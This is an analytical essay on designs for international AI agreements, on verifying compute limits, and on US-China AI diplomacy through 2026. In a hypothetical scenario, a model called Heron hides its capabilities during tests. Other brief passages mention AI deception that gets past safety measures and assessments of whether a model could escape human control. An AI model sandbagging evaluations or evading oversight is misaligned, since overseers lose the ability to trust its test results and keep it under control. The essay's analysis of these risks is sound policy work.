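An example shows how a compute trigger differs from a warning-sign trigger. Suppose a company plans to train a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times Belfield's threshold. Its country has joined Belfield's agency and chips agreement, and all their duties are in force.

1. **Planning.** The company notifies its regulator and explains why it believes the training run is safe enough. It describes the abilities it expects, its security and its plans for testing. Independent assessors can send the plan back.
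2. **Security.** The regulator checks how well the company can protect Heron from thieves. RAND has a five-level scale for this, and when Belfield wrote, no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs.
3. **Training.** The data centre reports how it uses its chips, and outside testers examine unfinished versions of Heron.
4. **Release.** The national safety institute finds that Heron gives beginners real help with a dangerous pathogen. The regulator refuses to allow a release until the company has fixed this and the institute has tested Heron again.
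5. **International review.** The agency checks that the regulator applied the common standards. If the government had let Heron through, other members could stop selling advanced chips to the whole country.

Suppose the country has signed Wagman's pact instead. Heron's size matters only if it is an unusual jump, so training begins without special permission. Six months later, evaluators inside the company report that AI systems now do 60% of its research without human help, up from 30%, and that Heron has started hiding its capabilities during tests. Both changes exceed the limits the governments set beforehand. The company must stop using Heron to develop its successor until its safeguards have caught up, but it can keep selling its existing products.

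Both approaches can miss risks. Suppose a better algorithm lets the company train a second model, as capable as Heron, with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Under Belfield's rules, the company would not have to notify anyone before training it, although the institute would still test it before release. Wagman's warning signs would apply from the start, but they might miss an ordinary training run that produced a dangerous model without any visible warning. Belfield's assessors would have looked at such a run in advance.

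The two governments would also need to agree on who has to slow down after a warning. If only the company that reports the warning has to, it loses its lead by reporting honestly, and its government may prefer not to look too closely. If every laboratory in both countries has to, a government that is behind could exaggerate a warning to hold back the leader. A limited pause for the company concerned, with matching limits on the same kind of work abroad, might reduce both temptations, but the rules would be hard to draft.

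### How the designs compare

The last two columns of this table are rough judgments.

| Design | Trigger | Who runs it | Reward and penalty | Reliance on separation | Reliance on chip access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield: agency and chips agreement | Training above 10²⁶ operations | International agency and national regulators | Advanced chips, or none | Low | High |
| Trager and colleagues: certified regulators | Models above 10²⁴ operations; large developers and data centres | International organization and national regulators | Open markets, or import bans | Low | Moderate |
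| Scholefield and colleagues: conditional treaty | An agreed compute threshold | Network of safety institutes | Assurance about rivals, or a paused project | High | Low |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues: NPT+ | Spread of advanced AI to new states | The leading powers | Compensation, or loss of supplies | High between the powers, low towards others | Low between the powers, high towards others |
| Wagman: warning signs | Agreed signs of approaching danger | Expert panels and a wide coalition | Market access, or rising costs | High in subject, lower in enforcement | Low |

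None of the five designs is strictly separate from strategic rivalry in every part. The designs with the clearest penalties rely on trade, and trade penalties work best against countries that need American chips or markets more than the United States needs theirs. The Gulf states fit that description fairly well, but China fits it less and less.

Governments could start with a much smaller step, a duty to report serious AI incidents within about 72 hours, which GCSP recommends. These incidents would include the theft of model weights, damaging cyberattacks that an AI system carries out on its own, and deception that gets past safety measures. Aviation and nuclear power adopted similar deadlines without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. The duty would require neither a chip deal nor the power to order a pause, and it would give the incident channel of September 2026 specific reports to carry.

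The most credible penalty for breaking a real limit on both powers is the one in the stag hunt, where if one side stops restraining itself, the other stops too. This penalty needs no setup, and no third country can veto it. But it deters cheating only if each side expects to notice when the other has started to race.

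## Could anyone check that an AI agreement was being kept?

Each side in an AI agreement would want to know quickly if the other had secretly resumed racing. Most verification plans start with chips, because they are the part of frontier AI that outsiders can most easily count.

### Why chips stand in for uranium

Advocates of compute monitoring want inspectors to account for chips, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium and enriched uranium. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips running for months. Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning outsiders can find it, suppliers can withhold it and auditors can measure it.

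*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names the few companies that the supply of advanced chips depends on. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they use. Governments could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre and, as a last resort, stop production.

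Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it searched just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. An AI inspectorate would start with millions of chips already in use, whereas the IAEA had almost nothing to safeguard when it opened and could develop its methods as the nuclear industry grew.

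### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can find traces of undeclared work in a dust sample, but chips emit no radiation, and one that has run a forbidden program looks like any other. Data centres do give off heat, however. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a government managing to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

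Model weights are also easy to copy. Inspectors who find a secret training run after it has finished can switch off the chips, but they cannot know how many copies of the model exist. Running a model for a few users takes far fewer chips than training it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore limit their methods mostly to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and accept that smaller uses of a frontier model may still be dangerous.

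The nuclear comparison is weakest on quantity. A bomb needs a rough minimum of plutonium, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI ability. Some researchers would restrict work on those algorithms too, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check compliance. Checking this would be harder than counting chips, because a new algorithm may begin as one person's idea.

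As the compute needed for a violation falls, inspectors have to find smaller sites. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Satellites become unreliable at detecting clusters smaller than about 600 times that size. This is a good reason to track chips, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends, instead of hoping to detect rogue data centres.

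### What each check would reveal

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four claims that a government would have to prove:

- It produced its declared models in the way it says it did.
- Those models have the properties the rules require.
- It can account for all the work done in its known data centres.
- It has no hidden ones.

A cheat would go for whichever claim was easiest to fake, so a very good check on three of them could still be useless. The main proposals cover different claims:

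| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | What the chip is doing; chips sold before the registry began | Private estimates; no international registry |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether declared chips are present and intact | Undeclared sites | Design for AI, with long nuclear precedent |
| Usage reports | How much chip time went to research, training and customers | False entries, unless someone audits them | Design |
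| On-chip features | Which programs a chip has run | Older chips; flaws the maker put in or overlooked | Some security features in use; treaty versions are designs |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether a cluster's activity matches its declaration | Small violations within the margin of error | Design |
| Evaluators inside companies | What models can do and how staff handle risks | Projects hidden from the evaluators | Voluntary testing; no right of access for a rival's evaluators |
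| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff | Nearly ready |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites and intentions | Whatever the agencies fail to find | In use, but hard to prove to others |

The nearest thing to a compulsory registry is the Chip Security Act, an American bill to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. It would require a way to verify where exported chips are, such as inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite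 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The bill is still weak as a model for inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that on-site audits are only one of several options in the March text, and that "periodic" audits give a smuggler time to prepare unless they are random or at short notice. Beijing would also have little reason to trust a tracking device that Washington designed to keep chips out of China. A treaty could use similar technology, but engineers from both countries would have to examine it first.

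Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each AI company to log every job its chips run and publish the totals. In their illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They say the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but fuller auditing could keep the error to about 6%. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a check that reveals less about a company's work. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether each chip is in use.

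*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors visiting a data centre could compare the chips' identity numbers with the registry, read their activity logs and add up their total computing power. The superintelligence treaty goes further and would keep inspectors or monitoring equipment on site all the time. If this monitoring did not show what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This works with today's technology, but it is expensive. In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen.

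Baker and colleagues expect checks built into chips to eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but everyone would have to trust the companies that design and make the chips. Network taps, which read the data passing between chips, and power sensors could be added to existing data centres, and both sides could build them together. Nobody has yet tested any of these methods against a government determined to defeat them.

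Checks that rely on people need much less preparation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and almost ready to use, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after 16 years. Large AI projects employ many people who could report a violation. But rivals most need to hear about secret state projects, where an engineer would risk far more by speaking out than an employee of a commercial laboratory would.

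### An example with a million chips

Suppose a country declares one million AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, under an agreement that bans undeclared training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. How many chips would a secret 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations need?

1. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.
2. In that time one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ operations, or about 3.1 × 10²¹.
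3. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3.1 × 10²¹ gives about 32,000 chips, or 3.2% of the declared stock.

If inspectors can count the stock to within 1%, their count may be wrong by 10,000 chips. A gap of 32,000 would stand out.

Now suppose a better algorithm halves the compute needed for an equally capable model, then another halves it again, and the agreement lowers its threshold each time:

| Operations needed | Chips for 90 days | Share of the stock |
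|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 3.2% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 1.6% |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 | 0.8% |

After the number of chips needed for the run halves once, inspectors should still notice the missing chips. After it halves again, the number missing is smaller than their counting error, and the secret site may be too small for satellites to find. A cheat who lets the run take twice as long needs half as many chips, so can escape the count sooner. Growth in the total stock also makes missing chips harder to notice. With two million chips, a 1% error is 20,000, enough to hide the 16,000 that the run needs after one halving. Nuclear inspectors have the same trouble at large plutonium plants, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not keep halving.

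The country might instead leave all its chips in place and misuse some of them. Counting chips would not reveal this, so inspectors would have to rely on usage records. A 6% error in those records, the figure Dean and Larsen hope to reach, could hide the work of 60,000 chips, enough for nearly two secret runs of the original size. Their method is meant to show whether a company has moved a large part of its compute away from capability research. A 6% error may be small enough for that, but it is much too large to catch a single run.

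### Would inspectors notice in time?

Detecting a violation is of little use if the violator has already won. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop capabilities work and continue safety research, while their stocks of compute double every six months.

In Gan's example, the country that is behind at the start of the pause would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with its paused rival. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more compute. The rival would then have less time to discover the cheating and respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the pause goes on. Each government will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. The cost of the necessary monitoring reaches that limit almost 19 months into the pause, when the time to catch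 up has fallen to 6.9 months, and exceeds it after that.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the time the agreement can last from 19 months to almost 32, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends the original 19 months to about 25, because it makes cooperation more valuable. These figures describe an invented scenario and depend on assumed payoffs, so the direction of each change matters more than the exact number of months. Gan's target is Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to pause for five years. None of these versions lasts that long, though several improvements together might.

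The window shrinks because compute keeps growing. Countries could slow that growth by limiting new chips during the pause as well as the use of chips, but they would then give up commercial computing power along with dangerous research.

### Baker's optimism, three years on

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expressed "qualified optimism" about verifying AI treaties. Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, reviewed the checks used for nonproliferation, American and Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure. Weaker, earlier systems did fail, and ordinary nuclear safeguards missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria.

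This record is encouraging but limited. As Baker points out, it would not include violations that stayed secret, and few states are known to have seriously tested the strongest systems. The optimism also depended on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a small inspection system that they could strengthen later. Nuclear inspections grew in this way, from research reactors in the early 1960s to whole countries.

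Three years later, neither preparation is complete. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could evade checks on and around the chips until much more research has been done. No one has announced that the United States or China is inspecting the other's AI data centres, even under a trial agreement.

Research on how the United States and China might verify an AI agreement has become more cooperative. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, compares checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It finds that the methods are at different stages of development and calls for more testing with governments and companies. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) similarly argues from nuclear history that experts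 should do the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts and warns against planning only for the worst case.

Some sceptics reject the whole comparison with arms control. NIPP, an American think tank, argues that arms control can count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection is strong against any plan to verify "AI" as a whole, but weaker against a limit on very large training runs, where there is something to count. Koopmanschap and Barten accept the approach but still conclude that inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden sites as the compute needed for a violation falls, which is more troubling for the optimists.

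*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI system could not get around. Governments that wait for more dangerous AI before setting up inspections may therefore find the job harder.

### The price in secrets

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues from this episode that AI inspectors would face the same trade-off between assurance and secrecy, in a form that is hard to avoid.

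Daley builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the information a state needs to confirm a rival's compliance may also help it attack that rival. In Daley's account, attempts to solve one part of this problem can make another part worse. When governments restrict access to protect their secrets, some doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations in the records they receive, but also helps them work out secrets from those records.

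Nuclear inspectors found practical ways to protect sensitive information. Under New START, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. The IAEA's cameras did not transmit live pictures. In 1998 the agency reported that it had had no substantiated leaks of safeguards information since 1970.

AI inspections carry the risk that someone with access to a data centre's network might copy an entire model, whereas an inspector who sees the outline of a warhead cannot leave with the warhead. More precise checks also tend to reveal more secrets. A power meter reveals little about a model but leaves a wide margin of error, while a record of everything a chip has run could settle most questions but also expose the developer's methods. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing such data on small computer clusters that both sides have secured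 and that would report only whether the rules had been followed, but engineers still have to build these clusters.

Gan's calculation includes the money spent on monitoring but not the harm from exposed secrets. If governments feared exposure enough to make monitoring twice as burdensome to them, cooperation in the example would never begin.

Daley therefore considers a more modest agreement, under which both countries would declare their largest training runs in advance and neither would have to stop. Each would give up less, but the agreement would still need inspections to catch undeclared runs, and a country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

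### Why tests are harder to verify than training limits

To check a limit on training, inspectors have to establish how many operations a developer used. To check a testing standard, they need to know whether the developer tested the model it released, whether the testers tried hard to bring out its dangerous abilities, whether the results support the developer's claims about them, and whether there are other, untested models.

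Inspectors could use technology to answer the first of these. Baker and colleagues argue that if inspectors can establish which model, data and code a company used, they can then run whatever tests the rules require. But a dishonest developer may recognise an outsider's test and make sure the model passes. The wording of a question can also change a model's score considerably, as Scholefield and colleagues note, so two honest laboratories may disagree about the same model.

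Nuclear inspectors can settle a disagreement by measuring again, because their methods rest on physical quantities that independent experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent for predicting harmful behaviour by AI. Studying a model's internal workings may provide one some day, but the methods for doing this do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

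A testing standard may need less verification than a training limit. As with laboratory containment, a government gains little by pretending to take part, so shared procedures, published results and occasional visits can be enough for its rival. But if the standard requires a developer to hold back a model that fails, the government has the same reason to cheat as it would under a training limit, and inspectors have much less to measure.

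## What has kept the United States and China from agreeing?

The reasons the United States and China have not agreed on more are mostly political. Since 2024 they have agreed on two statements about human control, a dialogue, and a channel for reporting incidents. None of these needs an inspector, so verification has not yet been an obstacle.

### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

Fudan University traces the official dialogue to a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. Tarun Chhabra, of the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the Americans. The Chinese delegation, led by the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, wanted to talk about chip controls as much as about AI risks.

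Accounts of the American team differ. MacCarthy and Schonander describe it as technical experts facing political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the agencies involved, describes it as generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council. According to the briefing, the channel failed to last mainly because neither side had assigned it to institutions that could test frontier models or make decisions about them.

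On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). In mid-2026 the Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

Donald Trump took office two months after Lima, and neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post continued under his administration. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Unofficial talks continued in the meantime. Brookings has held a dialogue with Tsinghua University since 2019, and its *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

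### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

In MacCarthy and Schonander's account, the turning point that revived the talks was an announcement by Anthropic on 7 April 2026. The company said that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their systems, but it included no Chinese institution and turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. This gave Chinese officials a reason to feel shut out.

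Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that his science adviser had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, and that Washington had imposed new sanctions on Chinese companies over Iran. Trump and Xi still agreed to open a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks among the visit's three most important results, alongside those on trade and investment.

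China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan on 19 May. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced only a "dialogue between the two governments", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and did not define its scope. Some weeks later, the Asia Society noted that Washington had not yet issued a matching statement. Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, while the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Bessent expected the talks to begin within eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

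On 20 September Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the meeting as consultations on economic and trade issues, and mentioned AI in one line at the end. The Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

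The two presidents adopted the idea at their Washington summit later that week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American wording with that of China's State Council, which is nearly the same. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November". The passages on AI are only a few sentences long and do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

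Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that AI safety talks were "supposed to take place" alongside that meeting, but neither her column nor AsiaOne's report names anyone who took part. China's official account had one line on AI, about preventing its security risks and keeping it "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

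The most specific result is the agreement Bessent reported on human involvement in military decisions. Thorbecke calls this the lowest bar imaginable, though it goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent described it first as a rule for "any military decisions" and then as one for "major" operations. The first version would cover automatic air defences, while the second would let each government decide what counts as major.

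### Was safety kept apart?

The table applies the four forms of separation to each step. The entries are judgments based on the public record, and governments do not always publish their bargains.

| Step | Narrow subject | Separate forum | Specialist negotiators | Concessions on other issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | For the Americans only | Yes | Disputed | China sought looser chip controls and did not get them |
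| Lima, November 2024 | Yes, nuclear decisions | No, a leaders' meeting | No | None known |
| Beijing, May 2026 | In Bessent's account | No, a summit | No | None known |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | No, "risks and benefits" | No, trade talks and a summit | No | None known |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Yes, military decisions | No, a summit | Unknown | None known |

The two governments have apparently avoided trading AI safety for something else, which matters most to supporters of separation, but they have hardly tried to give it a forum of its own. The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, and the September summit also extended a tariff truce by two months, addressed Chinese rare earth exports and added controls on fentanyl ingredients, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The tariff truce and the planned duty cuts now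 await a fourth meeting between the presidents, in Miami in mid-December.

Discussing AI safety in the same forum as trade and other disputes is risky because China has often suspended talks on one subject to protest about another. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing broke off talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, lists this among several cases in which a political crisis ended unrelated talks. Climate change has nothing to do with Taiwan, so limiting an AI dialogue to a narrow subject would probably not protect it either.

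Taiwan remains the most likely cause of another break. Trump has called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip", and in September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, the Heritage Foundation (2026) reported. There is no public sign that he has offered to trade the weapons for concessions on AI. But if he approves the sale, Beijing may suspend something in response, and the AI dialogue would be an easy choice because it has so far produced little that China would miss.

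Chip controls have done less damage, since the presidents still discussed AI in Shenzhen days after Washington had tightened them.

Finance and trade officials have led the 2026 talks on both sides. Bessent is interested in AI and had warned American banks about attacks that use it, and Trump trusted him with the trade negotiations. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade with the United States. Both can reach their presidents quickly, which the Geneva delegations probably could not. However, the US Treasury has a small staff and little experience with AI, and He Lifeng does not control the Chinese agencies that regulate it. The Asia Society expected each government's choice of office to show how it thinks about the problem. So far both have treated AI safety as part of their economic relationship.

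### Safety as containment

Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. Their best evidence comes from American proposals. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that this would "require cooperation with China", but also that the United States should keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress. The Chinese Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

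Some Chinese commentators saw American interest in talks as a sign of weakness. According to the Asia Times, state media and commentators argued in July that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more controls to follow, whatever the two sides discussed.

Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, has described terms that could ease the suspicion. Both countries would have to share such things as incident reports and testing methods, and China would not accept risk reviews defined by the United States alone. The scope would have to stay narrow, so that "AI security" did not become an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange. She also wants developing countries to have a say.

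MacCarthy and Schonander offer much the same from the American side, since they would not use the dialogue to hold back Chinese models. This is a good answer for the dialogue itself, but the government that sends the American delegation also runs the export controls. Quartz (2026) reported that in July it was also considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models. A Chinese official has no particular reason to treat the dialogue as separate from these policies.

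### Who negotiates from behind?

American officials tend to think talks work because the United States is ahead. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. He thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chips.

Kimmel's experience suggests that China responds to being behind by trying to catch up. It appears to be building towards nuclear parity with the United States instead of accepting limits while its arsenal is smaller, and he considers this the better guide to its behaviour on AI. Under the proposal called Plan A, China would declare its computing power and pause training by 2029. Kimmel doubts that China would agree to either, because he expects it to see the deal as a covert attempt to contain it.

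If both descriptions are right, there is no time when both sides would want to agree on limits, because Washington would want to sign while it was ahead and Beijing would want to wait until it had caught up. Supporters of dialogue usually reply that limits can be left for later. An incident channel or a comparison of testing methods does not lock in either country's relative position, so both can join without first settling who is ahead.

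### How large is the danger?

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi took a more measured tone in Washington and spoke of keeping the technology under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*. But Thorbecke points out that Chinese officials also publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering.

Their technical documents are less dismissive. The September 2025 edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national standards committee, covered loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. This is Singer's main reason for expecting talks to go better than they did in 2024.

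Chinese companies were slower to follow. In an analysis that Thorbecke cites of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, only 3.6% had a safety report from the developer. Several large companies have since done more. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of frontier risks, DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of a new model. A few weeks of good practice are little evidence of how these companies will behave when safety loses them customers, but they weaken the claim that nobody in China takes the danger seriously.

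Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the presidents can give their officials political space to work by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, without a formal agreement on the risk. By that standard the September summit was a modest success, because officials who want to discuss the risk now have permission, though they do not yet have anything to offer.

### The fear of falling behind

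Leaders who think coming second in AI would be a disaster will accept a lot of risk to avoid it. Trump says "whoever wins AI wins" and has argued that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Cai sees a paradox here, because each side makes the other less secure by seeking security through a technological lead.

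Thorbecke answers that competition does not have to reward neglecting safety. The Communist Party wants control and has little to gain from a machine it cannot control, while American investors will not profit from a product too dangerous to sell. She expects more from these interests than from an agreement between leaders. Her argument is convincing for accidents that would embarrass the company responsible, but weaker when a risky step looks likely to succeed, because a company or government may accept a small chance of catastrophe to stay ahead.

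### Companies that ask for limits

In 2026 some of the strongest calls for restraint came from the AI industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development. Amodei called for restraint in a September essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call.

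In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned the call into a plan for American legislation. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let in independent evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause.

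David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, usually through rules that large companies can afford to follow and newcomers cannot. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants the law to require, and chip controls on China would help to protect its lead. But a power to block risky training would fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including Anthropic. A good rule can also benefit the company that supports it, so the company's motives do not show whether the rule is good.

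Critics in both capitals rejected the companies' proposals for different reasons, which complicates diplomacy. Beijing saw an American company trying to contain China, while Sacks thought the same company was trying to burden its American competitors. Weaker chip controls might reassure Beijing but would lose support in Congress, where many members want tighter ones.

American politics also limits what a negotiator could promise. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Some people in Washington see even this as the start of a licensing system. The government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no power to stop a release, and the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. If Bessent promised that American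 companies would test every frontier model to an agreed standard, keeping that promise would require the companies' voluntary cooperation or a new law.

China has more authority over its companies than the United States does, and its internet regulator already requires security assessments before developers can offer large language models to the public. But Beijing might not find an agreement easier to carry out, because power over AI is divided among regulators, economic planners, the security services and the army. The Asia Society finds no Chinese body that both specialises in frontier risks and has authority across these areas.

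### Finding the right counterpart

The delegations that met in New York were better matched than those in Geneva, since both were made up of finance and trade officials, but neither was very well suited to the subject. MacCarthy and Schonander want each government to pair senior officials with technical experts. They fear the talks will turn political again if China sends a high party figure such as Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

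Sending the experts is difficult because the two countries organise them differently. CAISI is a government agency that tests models. Its nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of universities, laboratories and institutes that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025. American officials have also had little serious contact with China's safety researchers, even at conferences both attended.

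The Asia Society proposes several connected channels instead of one delegation. Technical bodies would compare tests, diplomats and security officials would supervise them, and leaders would approve the results. The society expects this to take at least one to two years. As a quicker step, Kimmel suggests that Washington ask companies and researchers which safety work would suffer without China's involvement. Washington made a similar request after the May summit, when it asked the public to comment on plans for a US-China Board of Trade, including changes to tariffs.

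Badly matched delegations are probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove, since each government chooses its own. Better delegations would also make the remaining disagreements clearer. In Geneva the two sides never got far enough into the technical questions to learn how much they disagreed about them.

### What experts proposed in September 2026

Two weeks before the Washington summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. They worried that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a cyberattack, leaving a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

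Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or fall into the wrong hands, and the country under attack could not easily tell that from an order. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) sets out Jiang's proposals:

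- AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems.
- Energy, finance and healthcare systems should have special protection.
- The two governments should agree on what "meaningful human control" requires, so that they do not use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.
- Their armed forces should have a hotline for AI incidents.

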